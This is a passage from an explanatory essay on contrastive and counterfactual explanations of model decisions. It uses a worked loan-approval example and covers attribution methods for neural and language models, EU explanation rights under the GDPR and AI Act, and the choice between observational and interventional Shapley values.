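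These conditions are too permissive when applied literally to the loan. The applicant's history of 1 is a cause of the referral. The model would approve a different applicant with an income of 1 and a history of 3, and that history is a cause of the approval, since the model would refuse the same person with a very bad history. So "a history of 1 instead of 3" meets the conditions for explaining why the model referred our applicant rather than approving her. Yet no change to our applicant's history would have got her approved. Miller says informally that an explanation should cite the fewest changes that make the foil true, which would exclude history, but his formal conditions don't require this. The problem doesn't arise with the arthropods because each type has exactly one value for each feature.

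*Why this and not that?* (2025) avoids the problem with a logical definition that states separately what the actual and imagined cases share. An answer consists of three statements, which should be as short as possible. The first, χ, is true of both cases. The second, θ, is true of the actual case, and with χ it guarantees the fact and rules out the foil. The third, θ′, replaces θ in the imagined case, and with χ it guarantees the foil and rules out the fact. For the loan, χ could be "history plus 0.5 is more than debt", θ "income is below −0.25" and θ′ "income is above −0.25". History is now in the shared statement, so it isn't presented as a difference between the cases.

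Miller treats "why P here but Q there?" as a separate type of question, and calls Q a surrogate instead of a foil. The conditions are simpler because P and Q both happened, so there is no imagined case. One setting must be part of a cause of P and the other part of a cause of Q, each in its own situation. Again, the two settings must have nothing in common.

Surrogates are easy to find, since a bank has plenty of approved applications on file, but they bring in irrelevant differences. Suppose the applicant compares herself with an exactly average man, who has a 0 for every feature. His scores are 1 for approval, 0.5 for referral and 0 for refusal, so the model approves him. He differs from her in income, history and debt, which all cause both outcomes, so all three count as contrastive causes. But if we give her his values one at a time, only his income gets her approved. His debt leaves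 her with a referral, and his history gets her refused.

Miller's general version also covers comparisons between two models. Suppose the bank replaces its approval formula with 2 × history + 1, and the applicant asks why the bank referred her in March but approved her in April. Her features are the same in both months, so describing her cannot explain the different decisions, and only the change of formula can.

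### Subtracting one score from another

For a model that picks the output with the highest score, subtracting the foil's score from the fact's is a much simpler way to remove what the two have in common.

Refer − approve = (history + 0.5) − (2 × income + history + 1) = −0.5 − 2 × income

Refer − refuse = history + 0.5 − debt

For this applicant the differences are 0.5 and 0.7. History has the same weight in the formulas for referral and approval, so it cancels, and only income separates the two. In the comparison between referral and refusal, her good history counted for referral and her debt counted against it, while income does not appear.

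Explaining the referral score alone would give a different answer. The score is history + 0.5, so history is the only feature that contributes to it. This correctly explains why the score is 1.5, but it would mislead an applicant who expected approval, because her history raised the approval score by the same amount.

In a neural network the input features are usually many layers away from the scores, but the last step is often just as simple. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, apply the subtraction there. Let **h** be the activation just before the scores, and let **w**<sub>y</sub> be the weights for option y, so that the score for y is **w**<sub>y</sub>·**h**. The *contrastive direction* is

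**u** = **w**<sub>fact</sub> − **w**<sub>foil</sub>

The model prefers the fact to the foil exactly when **u**·**h** is positive. A direction at right angles to **u** adds the same amount to both scores, so we can discard it without affecting the comparison. To do this, we project the activation onto **u**:

C(**h**) = (**u**·**h** / **u**·**u**) **u**

In the loan model we can take **h** to be (income, history, debt, 1), where the final 1 multiplies the constant terms. For referral against approval, **u** is (0, 1, 0, 0.5) − (2, 1, 0, 1) = (−2, 0, 0, −0.5). As in the algebra above, the zeros mean that history and debt don't affect the choice between the two. Since **u** contains only weights, it is the same for every applicant, whereas the projection also depends on the applicant's features.

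The projection is still a list of numbers with no obvious meaning in a real network. To find out which words or concepts matter, Jacovi and colleagues intervene on them and see how the model's preference changes. The model turns its scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If p is the probability before the intervention and q the probability afterwards, the measure is

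δ = p<sub>fact</sub> / (p<sub>fact</sub> + p<sub>foil</sub>) − q<sub>fact</sub> / (q<sub>fact</sub> + q<sub>foil</sub>)

Each fraction is the probability of the fact, assuming that the output is either the fact or the foil. Hitchcock made the same assumption in his analysis of contrasts. Each fraction equals 1/(1 + e<sup>−**u**·**h**</sup>), so it depends only on the difference between the two scores. Projecting onto **u** preserves that difference, so it never changes δ.

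If we treat the loan scores in this way and set one feature at a time to its average of 0, the probability of referral falls by these amounts (a negative number means that it rises):

| Feature set to 0 | Among all three options | Referral against approval | Referral against refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0 |
| History | 0.14 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Debt | −0.07 | 0 | −0.15 |

Income and history look about equally important across all three options, but this result averages over two questions and is wrong for both.

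### Word overlap, negation and gender

Jacovi and colleagues tried this on RoBERTa-large, a language model they had trained to decide whether one sentence (the premise) *entails* another (the hypothesis), *contradicts* it or is *neutral* (leaves it open). Earlier research had found that such models take shortcuts. For example, they tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share their words, although "the dog chased the cat" does not entail "the cat chased the dog".

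To measure the effect of word overlap, the researchers removed it from the model's last-layer activations. They trained a linear classifier to detect overlap, erased the direction it used, and repeated this until no linear classifier could detect overlap. When the model had predicted entailment, the effect was 0.433 with neutral as the foil but only 0.006 with contradiction. So the model used overlap to tell entailment from neutral, but hardly at all to tell it from contradiction.

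The model's outputs alone would not have revealed this. When all the content words in the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, the model predicted entailment 64.4% of the time, contradiction 29.2% and neutral 6.3%. Anyone who had only these figures would expect word overlap to favour entailment over contradiction as well, though less strongly than over neutral.

Still, a figure near zero is weaker evidence than a large one. The erasure removes only information that a linear classifier can find, and only from the last layer. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have used a concept in an earlier layer even if erasing it from the last layer changes nothing. Something like this may have happened with negation. Erasing negation gave inconclusive results, so two of the researchers rewrote hypotheses by hand, adding a negation without changing the meaning. For example, "The street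 is crowded" became "The street is not empty". In this test, negation did count as evidence for contradiction over entailment (0.195) and, less strongly, over neutral (0.051).

They also checked whether the method could find a cause they had planted. They put "Indeed," at the start of every hypothesis that the premise entailed and "Though," at the start of the others, then trained a model on this data. The method should have ranked the planted word as most important whenever entailment was the fact or the foil, but not otherwise. It got this right in 98.45% of cases. When they planted words for contradiction or neutral instead, it was right in 96.9% and 96.1% of cases, respectively.

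A second set of experiments, in which a model predicted one of 27 professions from a short biography, kept the concept fixed and ranked the foils. Erasing gender had the largest effect on the choice of paralegal over attorney, at 0.804, followed by professor over teacher, at 0.225. In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men. Masking names and pronouns in the text also identified attorney as the main foil for paralegal, but the effect was only about 0.105. The gap may arise partly because other words in a biography hint at gender, and partly because erasing everything that correlates with gender also erases some of what distinguishes paralegals from attorneys.

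The method handles one foil at a time, so a model that chooses among 27 professions has 26 possible contrastive explanations for each prediction. Jacovi and colleagues found that an explanation without a stated foil usually highlighted the same words as one of the contrastive explanations, which suggests that it had an implicit foil that nobody chose. But the foil with the largest effect on the model may not be the one the user has in mind.

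Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, try to guess the user's foil in home automation, where each action follows from a rule with conditions. They score every rule by whether the user wrote it, how often it fires, how often the system has explained it before, and how similar its conditions are to those of the rule that fired. The rule with the best overall score supplies the foil.

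They are less careful with the template for the explanation than with the choice of foil. It reads "*this action* occurred instead of *that action* because", followed by the conditions of the rule that fired. If the air conditioning came on instead of the fan, the explanation could cite the heat and the presence of someone in the room even if the fan's rule had the same conditions. Miller criticized earlier systems for this, saying they took contrastive questions seriously but didn't give contrastive explanations.

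### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this form in 2017 for people affected by automated decisions, and recommended looking for the smallest change that produces the desired result. The bank already gave one in its reply about the model, when it said the model would have approved the applicant if her income had been above −0.25.

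Such a sentence mentions only the input and the output, but it is still a claim about the model. Finding one doesn't require access to the weights, since one can try different inputs until the output changes. (Language models can also produce counterfactuals about their own outputs, but these are only claims until somebody tests them.)

Herbold and colleagues distinguish contrastive explanations, which give the reason the fact occurred and the foil did not, from counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have brought the foil about. For our applicant, both cite income, because only income separates referral from approval and a higher income is enough to get her approved. In general, both cite the same factors if changing those factors is enough to make the foil the output.

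They can come apart when there is a third option. Take an applicant with the same income and history but a debt of 2. Her scores are 1.0 for approval, 1.5 for referral and 2.0 for refusal, so the model refuses her. She asks why it refused her rather than approving her:

Refuse − approve = debt − 2 × income − history − 1 = 1

Her debt is part of this difference, and if it were below 1, approval would score higher than refusal. But the model would then refer her, not approve her. With a debt of 0.8, for example, she would be in the same position as our original applicant. So debt correctly explains part of the difference between the two scores, but "pay off some of your debt" is bad advice for somebody who wants an approval.

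A counterfactual can also fail to answer a contrastive question when nobody specifies the foil. "If your history had been below 0.3, the model would have refused you" is true of the original applicant, who was referred, but it doesn't help her if she wanted to know why she wasn't approved.

Even with a specified foil, many changes may produce it, and which one is smallest depends on how we measure. If we add up the sizes of the changes to the three features, the smallest change that gets the applicant with a debt of 2 approved is raising her income by just over half a standard deviation. If we use straight-line distance instead, the smallest change is raising her income by about a third of a standard deviation, improving her history by about a sixth and cutting her debt by about a sixth. Both counterfactuals are true of the same model. Subtracting scores does not require choosing a measure,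 but it also doesn't identify what she could change to get approved.

### Why a language model chose this word

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from a large vocabulary. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model may choose "are". Everything that makes a verb likely there helps to explain that choice. But if we ask why the model chose "are" rather than "is", the answer should be the plural "keys".

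Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig brought contrastive questions of this kind to language models in 2022. They took existing methods for attributing a model's output to the words before it and applied them to the difference between the outputs for two candidate words.

*The Unheard Alternative* (2025) extends the approach to speech. It considers a model that hears an English speaker say "curious" and has to translate it into Italian, as either the feminine "curiosa" or the masculine "curioso". The English word has no gender, so explaining only why the model produced the Italian for "curious" would leave out why it chose one gender over the other. A contrastive explanation marks the regions of the audio that favoured one form over the other. The study compares two ways of scoring this preference, by a difference and by a relative measure.

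*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses contrasts to debug language models. The fact is the model's first wrong token, and the foil is a token that would have corrected the output. The method starts from the difference between the two tokens' scores, which is **u**·**h** again, with tokens in place of professions. It then works backwards through the network to the input, dividing the difference at each layer among the activations that produced it. In practice, it computes each share by multiplying the activation by a modified *gradient*. The gradient measures how quickly the difference changes as the activation changes. In the loan model, where no modification is needed, the gradient of refer − approve with respect to income is −2. Multiplying this by her income of −0.5 gives income a contribution of 1.0, and the constant contributes −0.5.

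In one example, a user forbids commas, but a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, writes one where "and" would have followed the rule. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma. It did not in Qwen3-0.6B, but it clearly did in Qwen3-4B, a larger model from the same series. This is a comparison with a surrogate, since the text is the same and only the model differs.

Finding a usable pair of tokens was the main difficulty. Tan and colleagues required that replacing the wrong token with the foil lead the model to a correct answer, and that the wrong token's score exceed the foil's by more than 1. They found such pairs for only 17.0% of the failures on a benchmark of agent tasks, about a fifth of those on instruction-following and coding, and 40.7% of those on mathematics. The other failures may have no single token at which the model went wrong, or none that the researchers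 could identify.

For the pairs that qualified, the attributions to input tokens usually seemed to reveal the problem, except in mathematics. The most common diagnosis was that the model had given too little weight to something relevant. But the researchers judged this by looking at coloured text and deciding whether it made sense of the error, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness. Their masking experiment is better evidence. Hiding the input tokens with the highest attributions, about two on average, was enough to stop the model from choosing the wrong token.

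When the input showed nothing useful, the difference between the two outputs was traced through the model's layers. In one case, a model wrote "First" when it should have begun its answer with a pair of angle brackets. The evidence for the brackets overtook the evidence for "First" at layer 16, but later layers added more evidence for "First", which ended 5.25 ahead.

Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained even after this. In one case the model had to continue "(1.0175)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 1.4" and wrote 0 where the next digit should have been 1. The fact (0) and the foil (1) are clear, but knowing which input tokens favoured the 0 does not show where the multiplication went wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest that finding the error would require tracing the calculation through individual neurons, which they leave to future work.

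## Explaining a decision and explaining a system

The applicant now knows that her income made the difference between referral and approval. The bank has explained one decision to her, but she has learned much less about the system behind it than she might think.

To explain a *decision* is to say why the system gave this output for this case. To explain a *system* is to say how it maps cases in general to outputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) already separated the two, under the names "outcome explanation problem" and "model explanation problem". (A *black box* is a model whose workings the user cannot see.)

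### A bank that refuses everyone over 60

The first bank ignores age. Suppose a second bank uses the same three formulas but refuses everyone over 60, whatever their scores. Our applicant is 40, so the second bank gives her the same scores and refers her too. If she asks why it didn't approve her, it can send her the same letter as the first bank, saying that with the same history and debt, she would have needed an income above −0.25. The letter is true and faithful at both banks, so a correct explanation of a decision can apply equally to very different systems.

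More letters won't help if they all go to people of 60 or under, because the two banks treat them all identically. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) proposes working from explanations of single decisions up to an account of the whole system, and calls for better ways to query a model "in the vicinity" of a case. Such queries won't help here either, because adding a year or two to our 40-year-old applicant's age won't reveal a rule that applies only above 60. The paper's suggestion of a "watchdog platform", where people pool the decisions they have received, would work better. One refused 61-year-old with an otherwise similar form would be enough to raise suspicion.

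The explanation also depends on the foil. If our applicant asks the second bank why it referred her rather than *refusing* her, a full answer includes her age, since the bank would have refused her at 61. But she was hoping for approval, so she has no reason to ask this.

The bank could close the gap by telling her what would have happened under every possible change to her form, including changes to several entries at once. But that list would give the output for every possible applicant, so it would already be an explanation of the system, though one too long to be useful. It would also have to cover every input the system uses. The 2018 survey notes that the methods it covers assume the features are completely known, whereas a black box might use information the user never provided. If the second bank looked up ages in another database, no change to her form would reveal the rule.

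Even a complete list of inputs and outputs doesn't show how the system works. The first bank's program computes three scores and picks the highest. Another program could first check whether income is above −0.25, then compute only the approval score if it is and only the referral score if it isn't, and refuse if debt exceeds that score. Ties aside, the two programs give every applicant the same result. But if an engineer raises the constant in the referral formula from 0.5 to 0.7, the first program starts referring people with incomes up to −0.15, while the second still stops referring them at −0.25. "How the system maps cases to outputs" can therefore mean either which output each case gets or the steps that produce it, and an engineer usually needs to know the steps.

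By contrast, anyone who has the formulas and the applicant's form can work out her result and what would have changed it. But they do have to work it out. The formulas alone don't show that her income was what kept her from approval, and for an applicant with a debt of 3, income wouldn't be the reason.

### Three things to compare with

Whether an explanation is about the model or the input depends largely on what the questioner compares the decision with. The obvious comparisons are with another output, another input to the same model, and another model given the same input.

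The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber have a similar list, which Miller reports in *Contrastive Explanation*. They distinguish three contrasts: why an object has one property rather than another, why it has a property when a second object has a different one, and why it has a property at one time but a different one later. The third doesn't distinguish a change in the model from a change in the input. If the bank refers our applicant in March and approves her in April, she may have had a raise, or the bank may have changed its formulas.

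Lipton's Difference Condition separates explaining a decision from explaining a system, with one further step. Under the condition, an explanation must cite a cause that has no counterpart on the other side of the comparison, so it can't cite anything both sides share. Lipton was not writing about machine learning, so what follows is an inference from his condition.

We can first compare our applicant with another input to the same model. The model referred her but approved the exactly average man, who has a 0 for every feature. The same formulas produced both results, so the explanation has to come from the forms. The results differ because her income is lower than his.

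Now take another model. A third bank gives income zero weight, so its approval score is just history + 1. Our applicant sends it the same form:

| Option | First bank | Zero-weight bank |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 2 × (−0.5) + 1 + 1 = 1.0 | 0 × (−0.5) + 1 + 1 = 2.0 |
| Refer to a human | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Refuse | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The zero-weight bank approves her, whereas the first bank referred her, because the two banks give her income different weights. The first bank multiplies her income by 2 and adds the result to her approval score, which lowers the score by one point. Her below-average income doesn't by itself explain why the decisions differ, since it is −0.5 at both banks.

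The remaining comparison, with another output, is the one people usually have in mind, and it is ambiguous. Given the same form, the first bank's model will refer her every time, so it would have approved her only if her form or the formulas had been different. "Why referral rather than approval?" could be about either. The answer is her income if we hold the formulas fixed, and the weight on income if we hold her form fixed. Miller holds the formulas fixed without comment, by defining the foil as one of the situations that a given model allows.

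| Compared with | Shared by both sides | The explanation cites |
|---|---|---|
| Another output | Not specified | Her income or its weight |
| Another input | The formulas | Her income |
| Another model | Her form | The weight on income |

An explanation that cites the model can still explain only one decision. Suppose the zero-weight bank also refuses everyone over 60. The comparison above would come out the same, because our applicant is 40. If she compares the first bank with the second, which has the same formulas plus the age rule, she has no difference to explain, since both refer her. Comparing two models on an input reveals a difference between them only if that difference changes the output for that input.

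### Whether an input explains anything without the rule

A natural objection is that the explanation citing her lower income is really about the model, so the division between citing the input and citing the model is artificial. Her lower income explains why the model referred her and approved the average man only because the model gives weight to income. At the zero-weight bank, the same difference in income would explain nothing.

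The first half of this is right, since the explanation's truth does depend on the formulas. But explanations always depend on things they don't mention. The philosopher Germund Hesslow, whose account Miller also summarises, gives the example of a barn that caught fire when somebody dropped a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen, but we explain it by the cigarette because the barns that didn't burn had oxygen too.

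Hesslow gives two conditions for a good answer. If the cause had been present in the comparison cases, they would have shown the same effect, and if it had been absent in this case, the effect would not have occurred. Our applicant's income meets both conditions. If the average man had her income of −0.5, his approval score would fall to 0, below his referral score of 0.5, so the model would refer him. We already know that his income would get her approved. Her history and debt both fail the first condition, because the average man would still get his loan with either one.

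The formulas determine whether each of these statements is true, but like the oxygen, they are not among the things that differ. The objection shows that an explanation can depend on the rule without citing it, which is compatible with the division.

The explanation "You were referred and he was approved because your income is lower" gives a little information about the model as well as the two forms, because it would be false at a bank that ignored income. It shows that income makes a difference somewhere between −0.5 and 0, but not where the line is, whether the line moves with debt, or whether there is an age rule. Readers who already know the formulas don't need those details, but others have to guess and may wrongly conclude that the bank refers everyone with a below-average income.

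An explanation that cites the model also depends on the input. The weight on income explains the different treatment at the two banks only because her income isn't 0. For an applicant with exactly average income (0), the first bank and the zero-weight bank compute identical scores, and for one with a high income, the zero weight is a disadvantage.

### What philosophers want explained

Carlos Zednik argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that how much of a system an explanation has to cover depends on who is asking. He takes his framework from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that we can describe the same information-processing system at several levels: what it computes and why, what steps it follows, and which parts carry them out. A person subject to a decision mostly wants to know what the system did and why, while a developer who has to fix the system needs to know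 the steps and the parts.

This fits the two programs that gave every applicant the same result. They differ only in their steps, so an applicant could reasonably be indifferent between them, but the engineer who changed the referral constant couldn't. It fits the age rule less well. That rule belongs to the top level because it affects which output goes with which case, but our applicant still has no use for it. So the level alone doesn't determine how many cases an explanation has to cover. We also need to know whether the person is asking about her own case or about everyone's.

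Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), asks instead when a model helps us understand the phenomenon it models. She argues that a lack of independent evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon is usually a bigger obstacle than the model's opacity. A network that recognises skin cancer from photographs can help us understand the disease, even if we grasp only generally what the network does and can't follow its computations in detail, because medical research already links the look of a mole to the risk of cancer.

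Her argument concerns explanations of the world, like the economist's reply about borrowers. A bank that wants to know why people default may not need a detailed account of its model if it has good evidence about defaults. Our applicant does need that account, because she wants an explanation of the model's decision.

The most demanding standard comes from *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their outputs by examining their internal parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by four requirements on its explanations, which a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), spells out:

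- They are *model-level*: they concern the neural network and not the software around it.
- They are *ontic*: they refer to real entities inside the model.
- They are *causal-mechanistic*: they trace a step-by-step chain from cause to output, and don't stop at a correlation or a general law.
- They are *falsifiable*: they make predictions that somebody can test.

"The model adds twice your income to the approval score" meets all four. "Our model is cautious about people like you" fails at least the second and third, because nothing in the formulas represents caution and no chain leads from caution to the referral.

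Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast "model-level" explanations with "system-level" ones, where the system is the network together with everything around it, including the procedure that selects words from its output. Suppose a language model gives "are" a probability of 90% and "is" 10%, and the software samples at random from these probabilities and picks "is". A model-level explanation can account for the 10% probability, but not for why "is" appeared rather than "are", because that choice was random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, as a way to explain the system rather than the network.

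So their distinction is about whether an explanation concerns the model or its input, while ours is about how many cases it covers. A model-level explanation may concern a single prompt, as in this example. If a bank's clerk overrules the model whenever he recognises a name, an explanation of how that bank maps cases to decisions has to include the clerk, even though he isn't part of the model.

### What European law requires

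The applicant may have a legal right to an explanation. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to automated decisions can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing for them. The word "logic" suggests an explanation of the system. But recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, mentions an explanation of "the decision reached", which suggests an explanation of the individual decision.

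The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. An Austrian court ruled that this was inadequate, and the Vienna court that had to enforce the ruling asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

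An expert appointed in Vienna had proposed that CK get the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have provided a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

The Court instead held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation both of how the mechanism works and of its result. It then narrowed what the agency must explain to "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using this person's data to reach a specific result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far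 different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

On this reading, the GDPR requires an explanation of the decision, and the explanation must cite the model. "Your income is below average" would not be enough, because it describes no procedure. A letter blaming our applicant's debts would also fail, because debt didn't keep her from approval and the Court requires the principles *actually* applied. This makes faithfulness a legal requirement, but the judgment does not oblige a bank to explain to one applicant how it treats all the others.

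The over-60 bank is a hard case for this standard. The letter about income fully answers our applicant's contrastive question, but the bank also checked her age, and under the judgment she must be able to understand which of her data it used. So it seems the letter must mention age, even though age didn't affect whether she was approved. If so, she is legally entitled to slightly more than an answer to her question. However, the Court didn't consider a rule of this sort, and a bank could argue that a check she passed is not a principle it applied in reaching her result.

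One passage of the judgment comes close to comparing two models. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK information, including a score, that showed *very good* credit standing, but the Vienna court saw clear signs that the actual profiling had found the opposite. The Court of Justice held that, if this is established, explaining the "logic involved" includes explaining the difference between the two results. If both results came from the same data about CK, her data can't explain the difference, so the agency has to say what the actual procedure did that equal weighting doesn't.

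Companies often object that their formulas are trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this objection must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which as a rule denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret.

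The right covers only decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. If a model passes our applicant's file to a human, that may not count as such a decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Recital 171, the decision need only rest "mainly" on the output, so a human may be involved. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a notice from the leasing industry's federation, confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. If a clerk refuses our applicant after the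 referral largely because of her scores, Article 86 is the more likely basis for a claim.

The organisation must explain to her, clearly and meaningfully, what part the AI system played in reaching the decision and what the decision's main elements were. The second explains the decision. The first is about the system only in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's wide sense, because it covers what the model contributed and what the clerk did with it. Neither requirement obliges the organisation to describe how the model maps cases to outputs. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants the explanations to be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively, which is close to the purpose the Court of Justice gave the GDPR right.

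It is not entirely clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. On the face of the text, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems but did not mention Article 86. For systems like credit scoring, the postponed rules start only on 2 December 2027, and they include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it is hard to see how it can have its full effect before then.

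The new regulation also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules start from the Act, except for its outright prohibitions, unless the systems' design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this means that a bank could keep using today's credit model indefinitely without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, as long as it did not significantly change the design.

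Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and according to a commentary from AlgoSoc, the GDPR's equivalent overshadows it. Our applicant would use the GDPR anyway if the refusal were fully automated.

Neither right gives her an explanation of the system, but public authorities can ask for more. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their tasks. Under the 2026 regulation, bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right not to be discriminated against, can obtain documentation about an AI system through the market surveillance authority. An equality body might use this documentation to learn how the second bank treats applicants aged 61.

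## When a feature attribution describes the input or the data instead of the model

The bank could also answer the applicant with a *feature attribution*, a list of numbers showing how much each entry on her form contributed to the referral. Some popular attribution methods produce numbers that mostly reflect the applicant's form, or the bank's customers in general. These numbers still look like an explanation of the model, because the bank has to run the model to compute them.

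We can check for this by holding the form fixed and changing the model. If the new model uses her income differently, the number for income should change. At the zero-weight bank, where income has no effect on any score, that number should be zero. A list that repeated her form would fail this check because it would be the same at both banks.

A feature that the model does not use, such as postcode in the first bank's model, should get an attribution of zero for every applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call such a feature a *dummy* and this requirement the *Dummy* axiom.

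### Shapley values and absent features

*Shapley values* come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to share a surplus among the players of a game. The players join one at a time. The amount each player adds depends on who has already joined, so the method averages that amount over every possible joining order.

For a model, the players are the features, and the surplus is the difference between the output for this applicant and the average output. A feature "joins" when the calculation takes its value from her form. The model needs a value for every feature, so the calculation has to fill in the ones that haven't joined yet, and there are two main ways to do that.

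The *interventional* method draws the absent features from the whole population, regardless of what is already fixed. If S is the set of features that have joined, x is her form and X is the form of a random applicant, the value of S is the average

v(S) = E[f(x<sub>S</sub>, X<sub>rest</sub>)]

The *observational* method draws the absent features only from people who share her values for the features in S:

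v(S) = E[f(X) | X<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub>]

To apply both to the choice between referral and approval, we can again subtract one score from the other, which leaves −0.5 − 2 × income. This margin is 0.5 for our applicant and −0.5 on average, so there is a difference of 1.0 to divide up. If history and debt are unrelated to income and postcode, both methods give them zero, and we can leave them out. The average margin then depends as follows on which entries come from her form:

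| Entries taken from her form | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Income | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Income and postcode | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The methods differ only in the postcode row. The interventional method fixes her postcode at −0.5 and draws incomes from everybody. The average income is 0, so the average margin is −0.5. The observational method draws incomes only from people with a postcode value of −0.5. Because the correlation is 0.8, their average income is 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4, and their average margin is −0.5 − 2 × (−0.4) = 0.3.

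With two features there are two possible orders. Each entry below is the change in the average margin when the feature joins:

| Order | Income, interventional | Postcode, interventional | Income, observational | Postcode, observational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Postcode first | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | **1.0** | **0** | **0.6** | **0.4** |

The observational method gives postcode 40% of the credit, although the model doesn't use it.

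The arithmetic is correct. Somebody who knew only the applicant's postcode would be right to raise their estimate of the margin from −0.5 to 0.3. But that increase reflects where people with different incomes live. If the correlation between postcode and income is *r*, postcode gets *r*/2 and income gets 1 − *r*/2. In a town where the two were unrelated, postcode's share would be zero, even if the formulas and her form were the same.

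Observational attributions change when the model changes, but sometimes only slightly. Suppose another bank uses postcode instead of income in its approval formula. Our applicant has −0.5 for both, so her margin is still 0.5. The interventional method now gives income 0 and postcode 1.0. Under the observational method, income's attribution only falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and postcode's rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If income and postcode were perfectly correlated, the observational method would give each 0.5 at both banks, and nobody could tell from the attributions which bank used postcode.

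### Why an unused feature should get nothing

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional method on causal grounds. If somebody overwrites one entry on the form, the other entries keep their usual distribution, and the interventional formula averages over that distribution. The calculation therefore requires no knowledge of causes outside the model, such as whether living in a rich area causes high income.

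In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, now a standard package for computing Shapley values. They defined its values observationally, but those are hard to compute, so they used the interventional calculation as an approximation and justified it by assuming that the features were independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop these efforts, arguing that the interventional calculation was already correct and the observational definition was wrong.

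Defenders of Shapley values often point out that they are the only attributions that satisfy a certain list of axioms, including Dummy. These axioms still allow a nonzero value for postcode. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that the axioms apply to the function v, which assigns a value to each set of features, and v can depend on postcode even when the model f does not. In the observational column above, adding postcode to the empty set raises v from −0.5 to 0.3, so postcode isn't a dummy in v. The uniqueness theorem doesn't determine how to build v from f.

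They also show the problem on real data from 442 people with diabetes. Their linear model used three of ten features to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The observational method gave nonzero credit to the other seven. Someone checking whether a model ignores sex, for example, could wrongly conclude from such numbers that the model uses it.

Estimating the observational values is also difficult. Suppose nobody else in the records has exactly the applicant's value for any feature. Fixing any one feature then leaves only her own record, so the first feature fixed gets all the credit. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same amount, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting people as similar if their values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other. This helped, but the attributions then depended on the threshold.

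Their own proposal, *Baseline Shapley*, takes the values of the absent features from a single comparison case. If we compare our applicant with the exactly average man, income gets 1.0 and postcode gets 0, as in the interventional calculation.

Even the interventional values depend on the applicant and the population as well as the model. For a linear model, a feature's value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's entry and the average. In a poorer population with an average income of −0.5, our applicant's income would get a value of zero, although the weight would still be −2. Janzing and colleagues rightly accept this consequence, because an average income can't explain why her result differs from the average result. But a feature can therefore get a value of zero even when the model uses it.

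### Forms that nobody would send

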